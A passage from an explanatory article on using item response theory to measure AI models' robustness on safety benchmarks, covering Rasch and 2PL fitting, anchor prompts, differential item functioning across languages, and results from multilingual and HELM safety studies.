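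Once the prompts' properties are known, each model's robustness follows from its own row. Both studies of safety benchmarks combine the likelihood with a prior, which is an assumption about plausible values made before seeing the data. Here the prior is the same bell curve, and the estimate is the robustness that scores highest when prior and likelihood are multiplied together. Spagliardi and colleagues find it by starting at 0 and repeating this step:

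new θ = θ + [ −θ + Σ a(x − P) ] / [ 1 + Σ a²P(1 − P) ]

Here x is the label for a prompt (1 or 0), P is the predicted chance of a safe response at the current θ, and Σ sums over all prompts the model answered. If the model did better than predicted, the estimate rises. The term −θ comes from the prior and pulls the estimate towards 0.

Suppose a model answers three prompts of discrimination 1 and difficulties −1, 0 and 2, and responds safely to all but the hardest. At θ = 0, the predicted chances of a safe response are 73%, 50% and 12%, which add up to 1.35 safe responses, compared with the 2 observed. The first step divides the difference, 0.65, by the denominator, 1.55, and moves the estimate to 0.42. A second step barely changes it. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the denominator, or about 0.8, so an estimate from three prompts is very imprecise.

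Without the prior, the same three responses would give an estimate of 1.24. The prior has less influence when there are more responses. If the model answered ten prompts at each difficulty and was again safe on two thirds overall, the estimate would be 1.03. With a hundred prompts at each difficulty and the same proportion of safe responses, it would be 1.22. This matters when models have taken tests of different lengths, because the prior pulls the estimate closer to the average for a model tested on few prompts than for an equally robust model tested on many.

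Other fitting methods are in use. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fitted the 4PL to the results of 12 language models on general benchmarks, using four established methods. All four predicted 71% to 72% of responses correctly. When the researchers split the test data in two and ranked the models on each half, the rankings disagreed on at most three of the 66 pairs of models. This is limited evidence that the rankings are reliable, because the group included some deliberately weak models that any method would rank at the bottom.

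The fitting method can matter more for discrimination. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted the 2PL in the program py-irt by stochastic variational inference, a fast approximation. Dhar and colleagues used the same program and approximation for the Rasch model but switched methods for the 2PL because they found that the prior outweighed the data. Some of Spagliardi and colleagues' discrimination estimates may therefore reflect the prior more than the responses.

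### Extreme prompts and small groups of models

The difficulty of a prompt is hard to estimate precisely when almost every model responds to it safely. For example, suppose 100 models all have a robustness of 0 and the prompt has a discrimination of 1. The estimated difficulty is −3.9 if two models respond unsafely and −4.6 if only one does. If none does, the estimate decreases without limit. One response or one judging error can therefore change the estimate substantially.

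Estimates of discrimination fail in a different way, when a prompt happens to split the models perfectly, so that every model above some level of robustness responds safely and every model below it does not. The steeper the curve, the better it fits, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that the estimate never settles on a finite value. Perfect splits happen by chance more often when there are few models. Suppose ten models each have a 50% chance of responding safely to a prompt, whatever their robustness. Of the 1,024 possible sets of responses, nine split the models perfectly in order of robustness. A benchmark of 1,000 such prompts would therefore contain about nine that look perfectly discriminating. With 20 models, the expected number is about 0.02.

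Human exams may have thousands of test-takers, while a safety benchmark may have more than a thousand prompts and fewer than 200 models. To check how reliable their discrimination estimates were, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models into two halves and fitted the 2PL to each half separately. They then selected the 25 prompts with the highest discriminations in one half, measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

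| Benchmark | Kept without priors | Kept with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

The priors made very high discriminations and extreme difficulties less plausible. Without them, a prompt with an apparent discrimination of 4 on AdvBench would typically come out at about 1.1 in the other half. Chance had inflated the estimates for most of the top 25 prompts, as it tends to do at the top of any noisy ranking. The priors lower these inflated values at the start, and the researchers report that most other estimates were left unchanged. Even with the priors, about a quarter to a third of the apparent discrimination disappeared when other models were tested.

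### Why the Rasch model keeps the raw ranking

If every model answers the same prompts, the Rasch model gives the same ranking as the safety scores. It sets every discrimination to 1, so the labels enter the step-by-step formula only through their sum, which is the number of safe responses. Two models with the same number of safe responses therefore get the same estimated robustness, and a model with more gets a higher estimate.

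Statisticians call the number of safe responses a sufficient statistic for robustness, meaning that the rest of the row contains no further information about it. *Sufficient and Necessary Statistics*, a note on rasch.org, describes adding the first two responses together, then adding the third, and so on, without losing any information about ability at any step.

A safe response to a hard prompt looks more impressive than one to an easy prompt, but both count equally toward the robustness estimate. In the earlier example, the three prompts had difficulties −1, 0 and 2. When an AI system is safe on exactly two of them, the Rasch model implies that the unsafe response was to the hardest prompt in 84% of cases, to the middle one in 11% and to the easiest in 4%. These percentages are the same for every level of robustness, so knowing which prompt the system failed does not help us estimate its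 robustness. Passing the hardest prompt and failing the easiest is unusual and may indicate a faulty label or a second trait, but the system's estimate is still 0.42.

When every model has answered every prompt, the Rasch model therefore ranks the models in the same order as their raw scores. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) similarly notes that in its own, more elaborate model, an item effect common to all models cannot change their ranking if they all answered the same items. The Rasch model still avoids the distorted spacing of raw scores near 0% and 100%, and it estimates each prompt's difficulty.

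Raw averages and the Rasch model can rank models differently when the models have answered different prompts. If each set in the worked example has the same number of prompts, A averages 81% over E and C, and B averages 69% over C and H, but the Rasch model puts B ahead by one unit. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), which tests how well language models predict their own behaviour, used the Rasch model to estimate general ability because not every model had taken every benchmark and plain averages were therefore skewed.

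### Choosing between the two models

The 2PL uses more of the information in a model's responses because it weights each safe response by the prompt's discrimination. Suppose three prompts have discriminations of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. A model that is safe only on the first gets a weighted total of 2, and a model that is safe only on the other two gets 1. The second model has the higher safety score but the lower estimated robustness. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) counts this weighting as an advantage over plain accuracy, which treats all questions alike. But discrimination does not measure severity, which matters for safety. A failure on a prompt about nerve agents could count for less than a failure on one about insults because it is weaker evidence of how the model does on other prompts.

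Safety prompts do seem to have real differences in discrimination. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and a statistical test rejected equal discrimination on all eight. However, two common criteria for choosing between statistical models, which both reward a close fit and penalize each extra parameter, gave different results. The 2PL scored better on all eight benchmarks under the Akaike criterion (AIC), where the penalty is 2 per parameter. The Rasch model scored better on seven under the Bayesian criterion (BIC), where the penalty is about 5 per parameter with some 170 AI models.

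The researchers attribute the BIC result to BIC's heavier penalty for extra parameters, and cite the tenfold spread in discrimination as evidence that prompts really differ. Their split-half test weakens that evidence because it shows that the highest values are partly due to chance. Safety prompts probably do differ in discrimination, but 170 models are probably too few to estimate any one prompt's discrimination precisely.

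Besides fit, supporters of the Rasch model care that the ratio between two AI systems' odds of a safe response is the same on every prompt. B's odds are always 2.7 times A's in the Rasch model, so a unit of robustness means the same thing throughout the test. In the 2PL, the ratio depends on the prompt's discrimination. B's odds are 1.6 times A's on prompts of discrimination 0.5, and 7.4 times A's on prompts of discrimination 2. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a prescriptive school that treats a constant ratio as a requirement for measurement, and a descriptive school that prefers whichever model fits the responses. When a prompt breaks the Rasch pattern, the prescriptive school inspects the prompt and perhaps removes it.

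*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) supports the prescriptive side with an argument from existing practice. Benchmarks report the total number of correct answers as if it summed up everything about a model's ability. By an established theorem, that is true only if the Rasch model describes the data. People who publish plain averages therefore implicitly assume the Rasch model, so questions that contradict it deserve suspicion. Stanford AIMS Lab describes an application in which experts checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each of several benchmarks and confirmed that up to 42 of the 50 were faulty. In safety testing, however, an unusual but important attack could also look suspicious, so automatically deleting questions that don't fit the model would be risky.

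Evidence from capability tests also suggests that Rasch estimates carry over better than 2PL estimates. Dhar and colleagues fitted both statistical models to the responses of about 100 language models to translated versions of the same questions. Across 11 languages of a mathematics benchmark, agreement on the order of the questions was 0.54 for Rasch difficulty and 0.19 for 2PL discrimination, where 1 means identical order. Discrimination was consistent when they split the language models into groups within one language, so the translation itself seems to have changed it. They also used each statistical model to select the more informative half of the questions, then ranked new language models on that half. The correlation with the ranking on all questions was 0.97 for the Rasch selection and 0.95 for the 2PL selection on the mathematics benchmark, and 1.00 and 0.83 on a multiple-choice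 knowledge test. The full ranking used plain accuracy, which weights questions equally, as the Rasch model does, so the comparison probably favours the Rasch model somewhat.

Testers can also directly estimate a language model's chance of responding safely to a prompt by sending it hundreds of times in separate conversations, with some randomness in the output. This would not work with people, who remember a question after seeing it once. The estimates can be used to check which statistical model fits. If the gap in log-odds of a safe response between two language models is about the same on every prompt, the Rasch model fits that pair. If the gap varies in size across prompts but keeps its sign, that suggests the 2PL. If the sign changes by more than chance allows, neither the Rasch model nor the 2PL is adequate, because which language model is more likely to respond safely depends on the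 prompt.

For models tested on different prompts, the amount of overlap may decide whether to use the Rasch model or the 2PL. The hand-solved example has four percentages, which are enough for the Rasch model's four unknowns once the zero is fixed. A 2PL with one discrimination for each prompt set has six unknowns even after fixing the zero and the unit, so it has no unique solution. Discrimination still affects the answer. If C's prompts had a discrimination of 0.5, the gap of 1 in log-odds on C would mean a gap of 2 in robustness. With a handful of models and few shared prompts, the data can support only the Rasch model. Its results then depend on an assumption of equal discrimination that those data cannot test. With more than a hundred models, a 2PL with priors is reasonable, and it is worth fitting both models to check whether the comparison of interest holds under each.

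## Anchor prompts, and prompts that are harder for some models than for others

In the worked example, researchers could compare A and B because both models had answered set C. Psychometricians call such shared prompts anchors. How well anchors work depends on which models answer which prompts, and on whether each shared prompt is equally hard for all the models that answer it.

### Ways of linking models

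The most reliable design is to give every prompt to every model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran their own evaluations to get such a complete table. Every prompt is then an anchor, and one odd prompt among several hundred has little influence.

Models can also be used to link prompts. If a benchmark is too large to fit all at once, researchers can fit it in parts and then put the parts on the same scale, because each model has the same robustness in every part. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes this procedure for capability benchmarks on which every model had answered every question. Exam boards can rarely use it, since few people could answer every question. The procedure assumes that the models stay the same throughout, but a provider can update a hosted model without notice.

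A design that requires less testing gives each model only some of the prompts, in overlapping subsets. The smallest example is A and B, which have set C in common.

Benchmarks that change over time can use a fixed anchor set, whose difficulties researchers estimate once and then keep. Suppose C has a fixed difficulty of 0 and a new model responds safely to 95% of it. The new model's robustness is 3. If it scores 50% on a new set of prompts, that set has a difficulty of 3. Researchers don't have to test A and B again. *Growing Pains* proposes this method for suites of capability tests, keeping the earlier anchors' values fixed as the suites add new datasets.

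Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, built a fixed scale for measuring how models refuse harmful requests. Nine models answered each prompt 40 times, and the researchers kept the 293 prompts on which at least one model was safe between 20% and 80% of the time. They then removed one AI model at a time and refitted the Rasch model. The order of the prompts hardly changed, and the removed model's estimate changed by 0.034 at most. A typical prompt's difficulty changed by 0.12, but one in twenty changed by more than 0.44. Across this and three other kinds of test, the typical change was 2.5 to 3.6 times what chance would produce if the Rasch model were exactly right. One likely reason is that some prompts are harder for some models than for others.

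A fixed scale also has a limited range. The nine models had robustness values from −0.76 to 1.05. Three of five further models from other families were above that range, at 1.78, 2.19 and 3.60. Most of the anchors are easy for a model at 3.60, so its estimate depends on a few failures. The estimate fell to 3.28 when the researchers added 47 prompts closer to that model's level.

### The network has to be in one piece

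We can check whether a design allows comparisons by drawing it as a network, with a line wherever a model has answered prompts from a set:

```
set E --- model A --- set C --- model B --- set H

set G --- model F
```

A path leads from A to B through C, so researchers can compare their robustness. No path leads from F to either of them. Adding the same amount to F's robustness and G's difficulty would change none of the predictions, so F could be anywhere on the scale. In the Rasch model, the responses determine all the differences only if the whole network is connected, which is called the connectedness condition. If F also answered some prompts from E, it would join the network, and researchers could compare it with A and B.

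Longer paths give less precise comparisons because the chance errors add up. With 100 shared prompts, the gap between A and B had a standard error of about 0.4. A comparison that chains four such gaps has a standard error of about 0.8. A prompt set does not count as a link between two models if both responded safely to every prompt in it.

Fitting programs may return estimates even when the network is disconnected. Marginal maximum likelihood, for instance, treats all the models as a sample from one bell curve with a mean of 0. Suppose a group of models like A answered only set E and a group like B answered only set H. Because the groups share no prompts, the program would put both at about 0 on average. The second group would lose its lead of 1, and H would look 2 units harder than E instead of 3. The output would not show that the comparison came from the bell curve rather than the responses.

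### When missing responses matter

Overlapping designs deliberately leave some cells empty. These gaps do not harm the fit if the reason for them is unrelated to the missing labels. For example, a tester may run out of money, assign prompts at random, or send harder prompts to a model that has already passed the easy ones. In the last case, the choice depends on earlier responses, but the fit accounts for those because they are in the table.

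Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a chapter on causal reasoning in AI evaluation, explains that a plain average is biased when some prompts were more likely to be chosen than others, and that known selection probabilities can correct it. Suppose a benchmark has 900 easy prompts and 100 hard ones, and a test draws 50 of each. The model is safe on 48 of the easy prompts and 20 of the hard ones, an average of 68%. But each easy prompt in the test represents 18 in the benchmark, and each hard one represents two. Weighting the responses accordingly gives a safety score of 90%. The chapter also describes an estimator that combines such weights with an IRT model's predictions and gives the right answer on average if either the weights or the predictions are right.

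Missing responses bias the fit when unsafe responses are more likely to go missing than safe ones. Suppose a model is safe on 50 of 100 equally difficult prompts. A filter on the finished text cuts off 25 of the 50 unsafe responses, which the testing software records as errors, leaving their cells empty. The table then has 50 safe responses out of 75, or 67%, and the estimate of the model's robustness is too high by 0.7. The correct score is 50% for the model without its filter and 75% for the whole product, where blocked responses count as safe, so 67% is wrong for both.

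### Differential item functioning

A prompt shows differential item functioning (DIF) if models of equal robustness but from different groups have different chances of responding safely to it. The groups might be model families, or the languages in which the models were tested. In symbols, DIF means

P(safe | θ, group 1) ≠ P(safe | θ, group 2)

One group's failing a prompt more often is not enough, because that group may simply be less robust.

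Suppose two model families both have a robustness of 1, but a prompt has difficulty 0 for one family and 2 for the other. Their chances of a safe response are 73% and 27%. A statistical model that assigns the prompt a single difficulty would estimate it as 1 and predict 50% for both families. Stanford AIMS Lab describes differential item functioning (DIF) as an effect of the group on the response that does not pass through ability. For example, a developer that trained its models against one particular jailbreak template would make prompts with that template easier for its own family without making the family more robust in general.

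*Differential Item Functioning*, a tutorial based on school mathematics tests, covers the main ways to detect DIF. The Mantel–Haenszel procedure sorts test-takers into bands by total score and compares the two groups' odds on the question within each band. Logistic regression predicts each response from total score and group, and if group still has an effect at equal scores, the question shows DIF. According to the tutorial, an item must show DIF to be biased, but DIF alone does not prove bias. The same is true of safety prompts. If a model family is in fact weak against encoded requests, a prompt that exposes the weakness shows DIF but still belongs in the test.

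DIF seems to be common in capability benchmarks. Dhar and colleagues tested translated questions and found that, on average, 48% of the mathematics questions and 32% of the multiple-choice knowledge questions were significantly harder or easier than in English, after allowing for each language's overall difficulty. The highest shares were 63% on the mathematics test, in Swahili and Telugu, and 69% on the knowledge test, in Swahili. The average shift was more than 1 unit on both tests, which is larger than the gap between A and B. These results come from models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, which may handle uncommon languages less well than large models do.

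Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for DIF between five model families, including Llama and Qwen. They scored models on five capability benchmarks, then again on the half of the questions with the least DIF, keeping the mix of subjects and difficulty the same. The overall rankings barely changed, but on four benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point swapped places, compared with 11% to 25% for random halves with the same mix. On the fifth benchmark, the low-DIF half produced no more swaps than random halves did. No family gained consistently across benchmarks. A lead of less than one point may therefore depend on which questions are in the test.

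### What one bad anchor does

Differential item functioning (DIF) does the most damage in an anchor prompt, because the error spreads to unrelated models and prompts. Suppose five anchors link last year's models to this year's. The two groups are equally robust on average, but one anchor has leaked into the newer models' safety training, which makes it 2 units easier for them. The researchers fit each year's data separately, then shift one scale until the five anchors have the same average difficulty on both.

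| Anchor | Difficulty for older models | Difficulty for newer models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 (leaked) | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 0.2 | −0.2 |

To make the averages match, the researchers add 0.4 to every value on the newer scale. This makes every new model look 0.4 more robust than it is, and every prompt that only the new models answered look 0.4 harder. If a new model's actual chance of passing one of last year's prompts is 50%, its predicted chance is 60%. Testing more models would not reduce this error, because it comes from the anchor, not chance.

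With 40 anchors, the same leak would shift the scale by only 0.05, so using many anchors protects well against a single bad one. The researchers could also notice that anchor 5 has moved by 2 units while the others have not, and drop it. But if all five anchors had leaked and become 2 units easier, none would stand out. The newer models would look 2 units more robust, and the responses would be the same as if they really were. Researchers can detect DIF in a prompt only by comparing it with other prompts, so they need a reason from outside the responses to believe that most of the anchors have not moved.

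### A safety test in ten languages

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) applied these ideas to safety. Earlier research had found that models are less safe in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese. A higher attack success rate (ASR) in Swahili could mean that models are less robust in Swahili, that Swahili prompts are harder in general, or that translation changed a few prompts. The researchers wanted to estimate these effects separately.

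The researchers used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages. They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most at four sampling settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times in each language, which produced 1.9 million responses. The researchers chose the number of repetitions by simulation. GPT-5.2 judged the responses, and on a sample of 300 it agreed with one human evaluator on 93% and with another on 97%.

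The statistical model is a 2PL with extra terms for language:

P(safe) = σ( a × [ (θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ) ] )

| Term | Varies by | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | model | robustness in English |
| δ | model and language | change in the model's robustness in that language |
| b | prompt | difficulty in English |
| γ | language | extra difficulty of the language for every prompt |
| τ | prompt and language | extra difficulty of this prompt in that language, beyond γ |
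| a | prompt | discrimination |

English is the reference language, so its δ, γ and τ are 0. Suppose a model has a robustness of 1, and a prompt has a difficulty of −1 and a discrimination of 1. In English, the log-odds of a safe response are 2, which is a chance of 88%. If δ is −0.2 and γ is 0.3 in Swahili, the log-odds fall to 1.5 and the chance to 82%. If this prompt also has a DIF (τ) of 1.5 in Swahili, the log-odds fall to 0 and the chance to 50%.

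The 2PL fit better than the Rasch model here by both the AIC and the BIC, whereas the Rasch model fit better by the BIC on seven of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' eight benchmarks. Each prompt in MultiJail has about 6,100 responses, which makes its discrimination easier to estimate, though many of those responses come from the same AI model at slightly different settings. The 2PL and the Rasch model gave similar robustness estimates, with a correlation of 0.98.

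### Forty anchors and a prior

The formula has too many terms for the data to determine. Adding 1 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 1 from every Swahili τ leaves every prediction unchanged. So the same responses could mean that Swahili is hard, or that each of the 315 prompts happens to be hard in Swahili. To fix γ, the researchers needed anchors, which here are prompts whose τ is close to zero in every language.

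They first set aside prompts that got safe responses less than 5% or more than 95% of the time, because these carry little information. For each remaining prompt, they estimated difficulty and discrimination separately in each language. They then used Lord's chi-squared, a standard DIF statistic, to measure how far these values differed from the English ones, relative to their standard errors. They chose the 40 prompts with the lowest average chi-squared across languages as anchors. A very narrow prior keeps the anchors' τ near zero without fixing it at zero.

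The usual method starts with all the prompts as anchors and removes those with DIF in repeated rounds. This left the researchers with no anchors, because the difficulty of nearly every prompt shifts in at least one of nine languages. When they skipped the 5%–95% filter, the method found anchors, but their range of difficulty was so narrow that the estimates of γ and τ were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.94.

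The other τ values have a horseshoe prior, which pulls most of them towards zero but lets a few stay large if the data clearly support it. This matches the expectation that most translated prompts behave normally and a few do not. The prior also makes the fit less likely to spread a general language effect over hundreds of small τ values. The absolute correlation between γ and the average τ was 0.08 with this prior and 0.19 with a normal prior.

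The anchors do not resolve every ambiguity. Whatever the anchors are, raising γ for Swahili by 1 and every configuration's Swahili δ by 1 leaves the predictions unchanged. How much of the effect is attributed to Swahili being harder, and how much to models being less robust in Swahili, therefore depends on the priors. This shift does not change the difference between two models' δ values in the same language, which is the kind of difference the study's most interesting result is about.

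### Models that are least safe in English

English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. The effect was largest for Grok's non-reasoning models, which answer without working through the request first. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict.

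| Grok configurations | ASR in English | ASR in Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 22.0% | 12.3% |
| Eight non-reasoning | 35.4% | 18.8% |
| Eight reasoning | 10.0% | 6.8% |

Counting configurations makes the result look better supported than it is, because different settings of the same model behave alike. With one setting per model, 6 of the 16 models were least safe in English, about the same share as across all configurations.

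A model might seem safe in Bengali only because it failed to understand the request. The researchers had another model check Grok's responses in English and three low-resource languages for signs of misunderstanding, which appeared in about 2% of them. After they removed those responses, Grok's ASR was still 6 to 10 percentage points higher in English than in the other three languages. People wrote the prompts in English, which might also make them work best in English, but that should affect every model family, and GPT shows the opposite pattern.

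On a second benchmark, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the reversal is not a quirk of MultiJail. However, eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations showed the reversal on XSafety than on MultiJail. Some models are probably less safe in English than in other languages, but which ones depends partly on the prompts and languages in the test.

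Defining θ as robustness in English also affects rankings. When the researchers ranked the configurations by θ instead of by ASR over all ten languages, 43% moved by ten places or more. Within a single language, the rankings by θ + δ and by ASR agreed closely.

How missing data are handled could matter for the safest models. The judge found 0.7% of the responses invalid or missing, and the researchers assumed that these gaps were unrelated to safety. That share is small compared with the worst Grok configuration's ASR of 28%, but it is about a quarter of DeepSeek's ASR of 3%.

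### What makes a prompt harder in one language

The researchers asked whether bad translation, cultural differences or both could explain τ. They measured translation quality with four automatic metrics. Its correlation with τ was about −0.10, which means it explains about 1% of the variation in τ. Ratings by native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali correlated even more weakly with τ.

A weak correlation can hide a large effect in a few cases. The native speakers rated 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible, and the average τ was 0.58 for these and 0.13 for the good ones. The most extreme example is a request for help with hot-wiring a car, which was mistranslated into Bengali as a question about warming up a car and got a τ of 8.2. The judge labelled 57% of the responses unsafe. Models may have guessed the original meaning, or the judge may have marked harmless answers as harmful.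 In either case, the high τ comes from a faulty prompt. If this prompt had been one of 40 anchors and the researchers had simply averaged them, it alone would have shifted the estimate for Bengali by 0.2. The largest language effects in the study are about 0.7.

This prompt also weakens one of the study's conclusions. The researchers report that large gaps are concentrated in physical harms, especially theft, and suggest that models represent physical concepts less consistently across languages. Among the 100 largest values of τ, the 18 for theft average 4.0. At least eight of those 18 are for the hot-wiring prompt in different languages, and the remaining ten average 2.1, slightly less than the values for discrimination. The weapons prompts, which average 2.7, are better evidence that models represent physical concepts less consistently.

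Some well-translated prompts also had a large τ. Native speakers looked at 30 of these and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to US social security numbers. Because there were so few cases, the researchers treat such mismatches as only a plausible factor.

### What the predictions can test

To check the fit, Zhang and colleagues hid part of the data and predicted it from the rest. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe response has a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

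| Prediction from | Random fifth hidden | One language hidden | One family hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IRT model | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.834 |
| IRT model without τ | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.807 |
| Safety rate of the prompt in that language | 0.894 | 0.500 | 0.863 |
| Safety rate of the configuration | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.500 |

Pooling the five random splits instead of averaging them gives the 0.940 in the study's abstract. The τ term clearly improves predictions of randomly missing results. It adds nothing when a whole language is hidden, because estimating how a prompt will shift in a language requires data from that language. For a new family of models, a simple lookup of how other models did on the same prompt in the same language predicts results better than the IRT model.

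The 0.875 is much higher than 0.500, but that comparison is too easy because no rate exists for a prompt in an unseen language. A comparison with the prompt's average safety rate in the other nine languages would be fairer, but the researchers did not include one.

A high AUC cannot show that the anchors are right either. Moving a constant from γ to τ changes none of the predictions, so a fit with badly chosen anchors could predict just as well as one with perfect anchors.

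### Anchors chosen from the data they calibrate

The anchors are supposed to fix the scale on which DIF is measured, but the researchers chose them by measuring DIF. If most prompts became harder in Bengali by the same amount, those prompts would appear to be free of DIF and the few unchanged ones would appear to have it. The procedure would then choose the wrong anchors and count the shift as part of the language effect.

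Zhang and colleagues first compared their choice of anchors with the results of methods that do not need an IRT scale. Logistic regression found much less DIF in the anchors than in the other candidates, but it still flagged each anchor in an average of three of the nine languages, compared with 5.6 for the other candidates. These methods match models by total score. A shift shared by most prompts would also change the total scores, so these methods could miss it for the same reason.

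Their main reply is a simulation in which they generated artificial responses with the dimensions of the real study, gave DIF to a known share of the prompts, and ran their anchor selection on the result. In two of the three scenarios, every prompt with DIF shifted by 0.46, the median size in the real estimates. In the third, they drew the shifts from the real estimates. The table shows how many of the 40 chosen anchors had DIF, averaged over 300 runs.

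| Prompts with DIF | Half harder, half easier | All harder | Drawn from the real estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8% | 9% |
| 40% | 2% | 34% | 17% |
| 50% | 4% | 60% | 27% |

The method works very well when the shifts go in both directions, but when they all go in the same direction, it is barely better than a random choice at 40% and worse than one at 50%. The good result in the scenario based on the real estimates offers only limited reassurance, because those estimates came from the anchors in question. The researchers call it a self-consistency check, not independent validation.

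Whether the method works on MultiJail therefore depends on how many prompts really shift, and in which direction. Dhar and colleagues' shares of 48% and 32% for translated capability questions suggest that the difficult range is realistic. But they also chose their anchors from the data, taking the questions whose difficulty rank varied least across languages, so their percentages depend on a similar assumption. Zheng and Yang selected low-DIF questions using models from half of the owners, then used those questions to score the other owners' models. This prevents chance patterns in the scored models from affecting the selection, but a shift common to most questions would appear in both halves.

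Bad anchors could have done moderate damage in Zhang and colleagues' study. If 60% of the anchors were harder by 0.46, simple averaging would shift the estimates for that language by about 0.28, enough to make the γ values unreliable and to change which prompts seem to have a positive τ. This shift cannot explain why Grok is less safe in English while GPT is less safe in Swahili, because a bad anchor shifts every model in a language by the same amount. The raw ASRs, which don't depend on anchors, show the same reversal in the same 22 configurations.

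## What joint estimation finds in existing safety benchmarks

In 2026, two research groups fitted the 2PL to complete or nearly complete tables of responses, where the choice of anchors matters much less. Spagliardi and colleagues released their study in June, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues released theirs in August. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research, an AI safety research programme, supported both groups.

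### What the two groups collected

Spagliardi and colleagues took existing results for four benchmarks from the HELM Safety leaderboard. They ran the other two, both multiple-choice tests, on 29 models in a day for about $100.

| Benchmark | Models | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | harmful requests in 314 risk categories |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | hostile dialogues written by people |
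| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | harmful requests |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | harmful requests in five areas |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | multiple-choice questions on safety |
| WMDP (Bio) | 29 | 1,273 | multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology |

For the HELM benchmarks, a response counted as safe only if the judge put it in the highest safety category. On WMDP, a correct answer counted as unsafe, because the questions test knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The researchers fitted each benchmark separately, so a robustness of 2 on HarmBench is not comparable with a robustness of 2 on AIR-Bench.

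Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran eight benchmarks themselves, on models with between 1 billion and about 1 trillion parameters. Each model answered each prompt once, at a temperature of zero. Of the 192 models, 169 had complete responses on all eight benchmarks, and 134 of those also had a valid label for every prompt. The closed models are mostly cheaper versions, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Some models are closely related, such as GPT-4o mini and its July 2024 snapshot, so the pool provides less independent evidence than 134 unrelated models would.

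### Raw scores give almost the same ranking

Spagliardi and colleagues compared the models' fitted robustness with their safety scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was between 0.97 and 1.00 on all six benchmarks. The Rasch model would have kept the order of the safety scores exactly, so the small differences come from the extra weight the 2PL gives to prompts with high discrimination.

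IRT therefore adds very little to raw scores for ranking models that all took the same test. Raw scores are misleading mainly when models took different tests, as A and B did, or when someone reads a gap of a few points near 100% as a small difference in robustness.

A correlation of 0.97 still allows some reordering, typically a shift of about five places among 77 models. Most of these shifts are probably between models with nearly equal scores, whose order could be due to chance.

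The comparison also can't show which ranking is better where the two differ, because it uses the raw ranking as the standard. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, the source of Spagliardi and colleagues' fitting procedure, addressed this for capability tests by checking results against accuracy on other benchmarks, and found that IRT made the results more valid. Spagliardi and colleagues consider that check unsuitable for safety, because safety benchmarks target different kinds of harm.

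*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, is an IRT method that estimates several traits at once from safety and reasoning benchmarks. The plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their performance on randomly held-out prompts.

In the multilingual study by Zhang and colleagues, the ranking by robustness had a correlation of only 0.81 with the ranking by attack success rate, mainly because the robustness ranking covered English alone.

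### Telling the safest models apart

On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models scored above 95%, but their fitted robustness ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues present this spread as an advantage of IRT, because models with similar scores, such as 95.7% and 99.9%, can differ by nearly five units in robustness.

With 1,000 prompts, those scores correspond to 43 unsafe responses and one unsafe response. Converting the raw scores to log-odds produces much of the spread, even without fitting any prompt properties.

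| Unsafe responses in 1,000 | Safety score | Log-odds of a safe response | Effect of one more unsafe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 6.9 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 6.2 | −0.41 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 4.6 | −0.10 |
| 43 | 95.7% | 3.1 | −0.02 |

The two models differ by 3.8 in log-odds. The fitted gap is 4.9, on a slightly different scale because discriminations are not all 1. Both figures depend on the same few dozen unsafe responses. A single label affects a model's estimate about 30 times as much at the top of this table as at the bottom.

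Chance therefore strongly affects how the safest models rank. Suppose a model gives three unsafe responses per 1,000 prompts in the long run. On a fresh set of 1,000 similar prompts, it has a 20% chance of giving one or none and an 8% chance of giving six or more. Its measured log-odds of a safe response would be at least 6.9 in the first case and at most 5.1 in the second.

The prior narrows the spread, and without it the safest model would be even further ahead. At the final estimate, the two terms in the numerator of the step-by-step formula cancel out. For the model at 6.06, this means the prior's pull of −6.06 is offset by responses that are better than predicted by the same amount. If every discrimination were 1, the fit would predict about seven unsafe responses from this model, which gave only one. For the model at 1.19, it would predict 44, close to the 43 observed.

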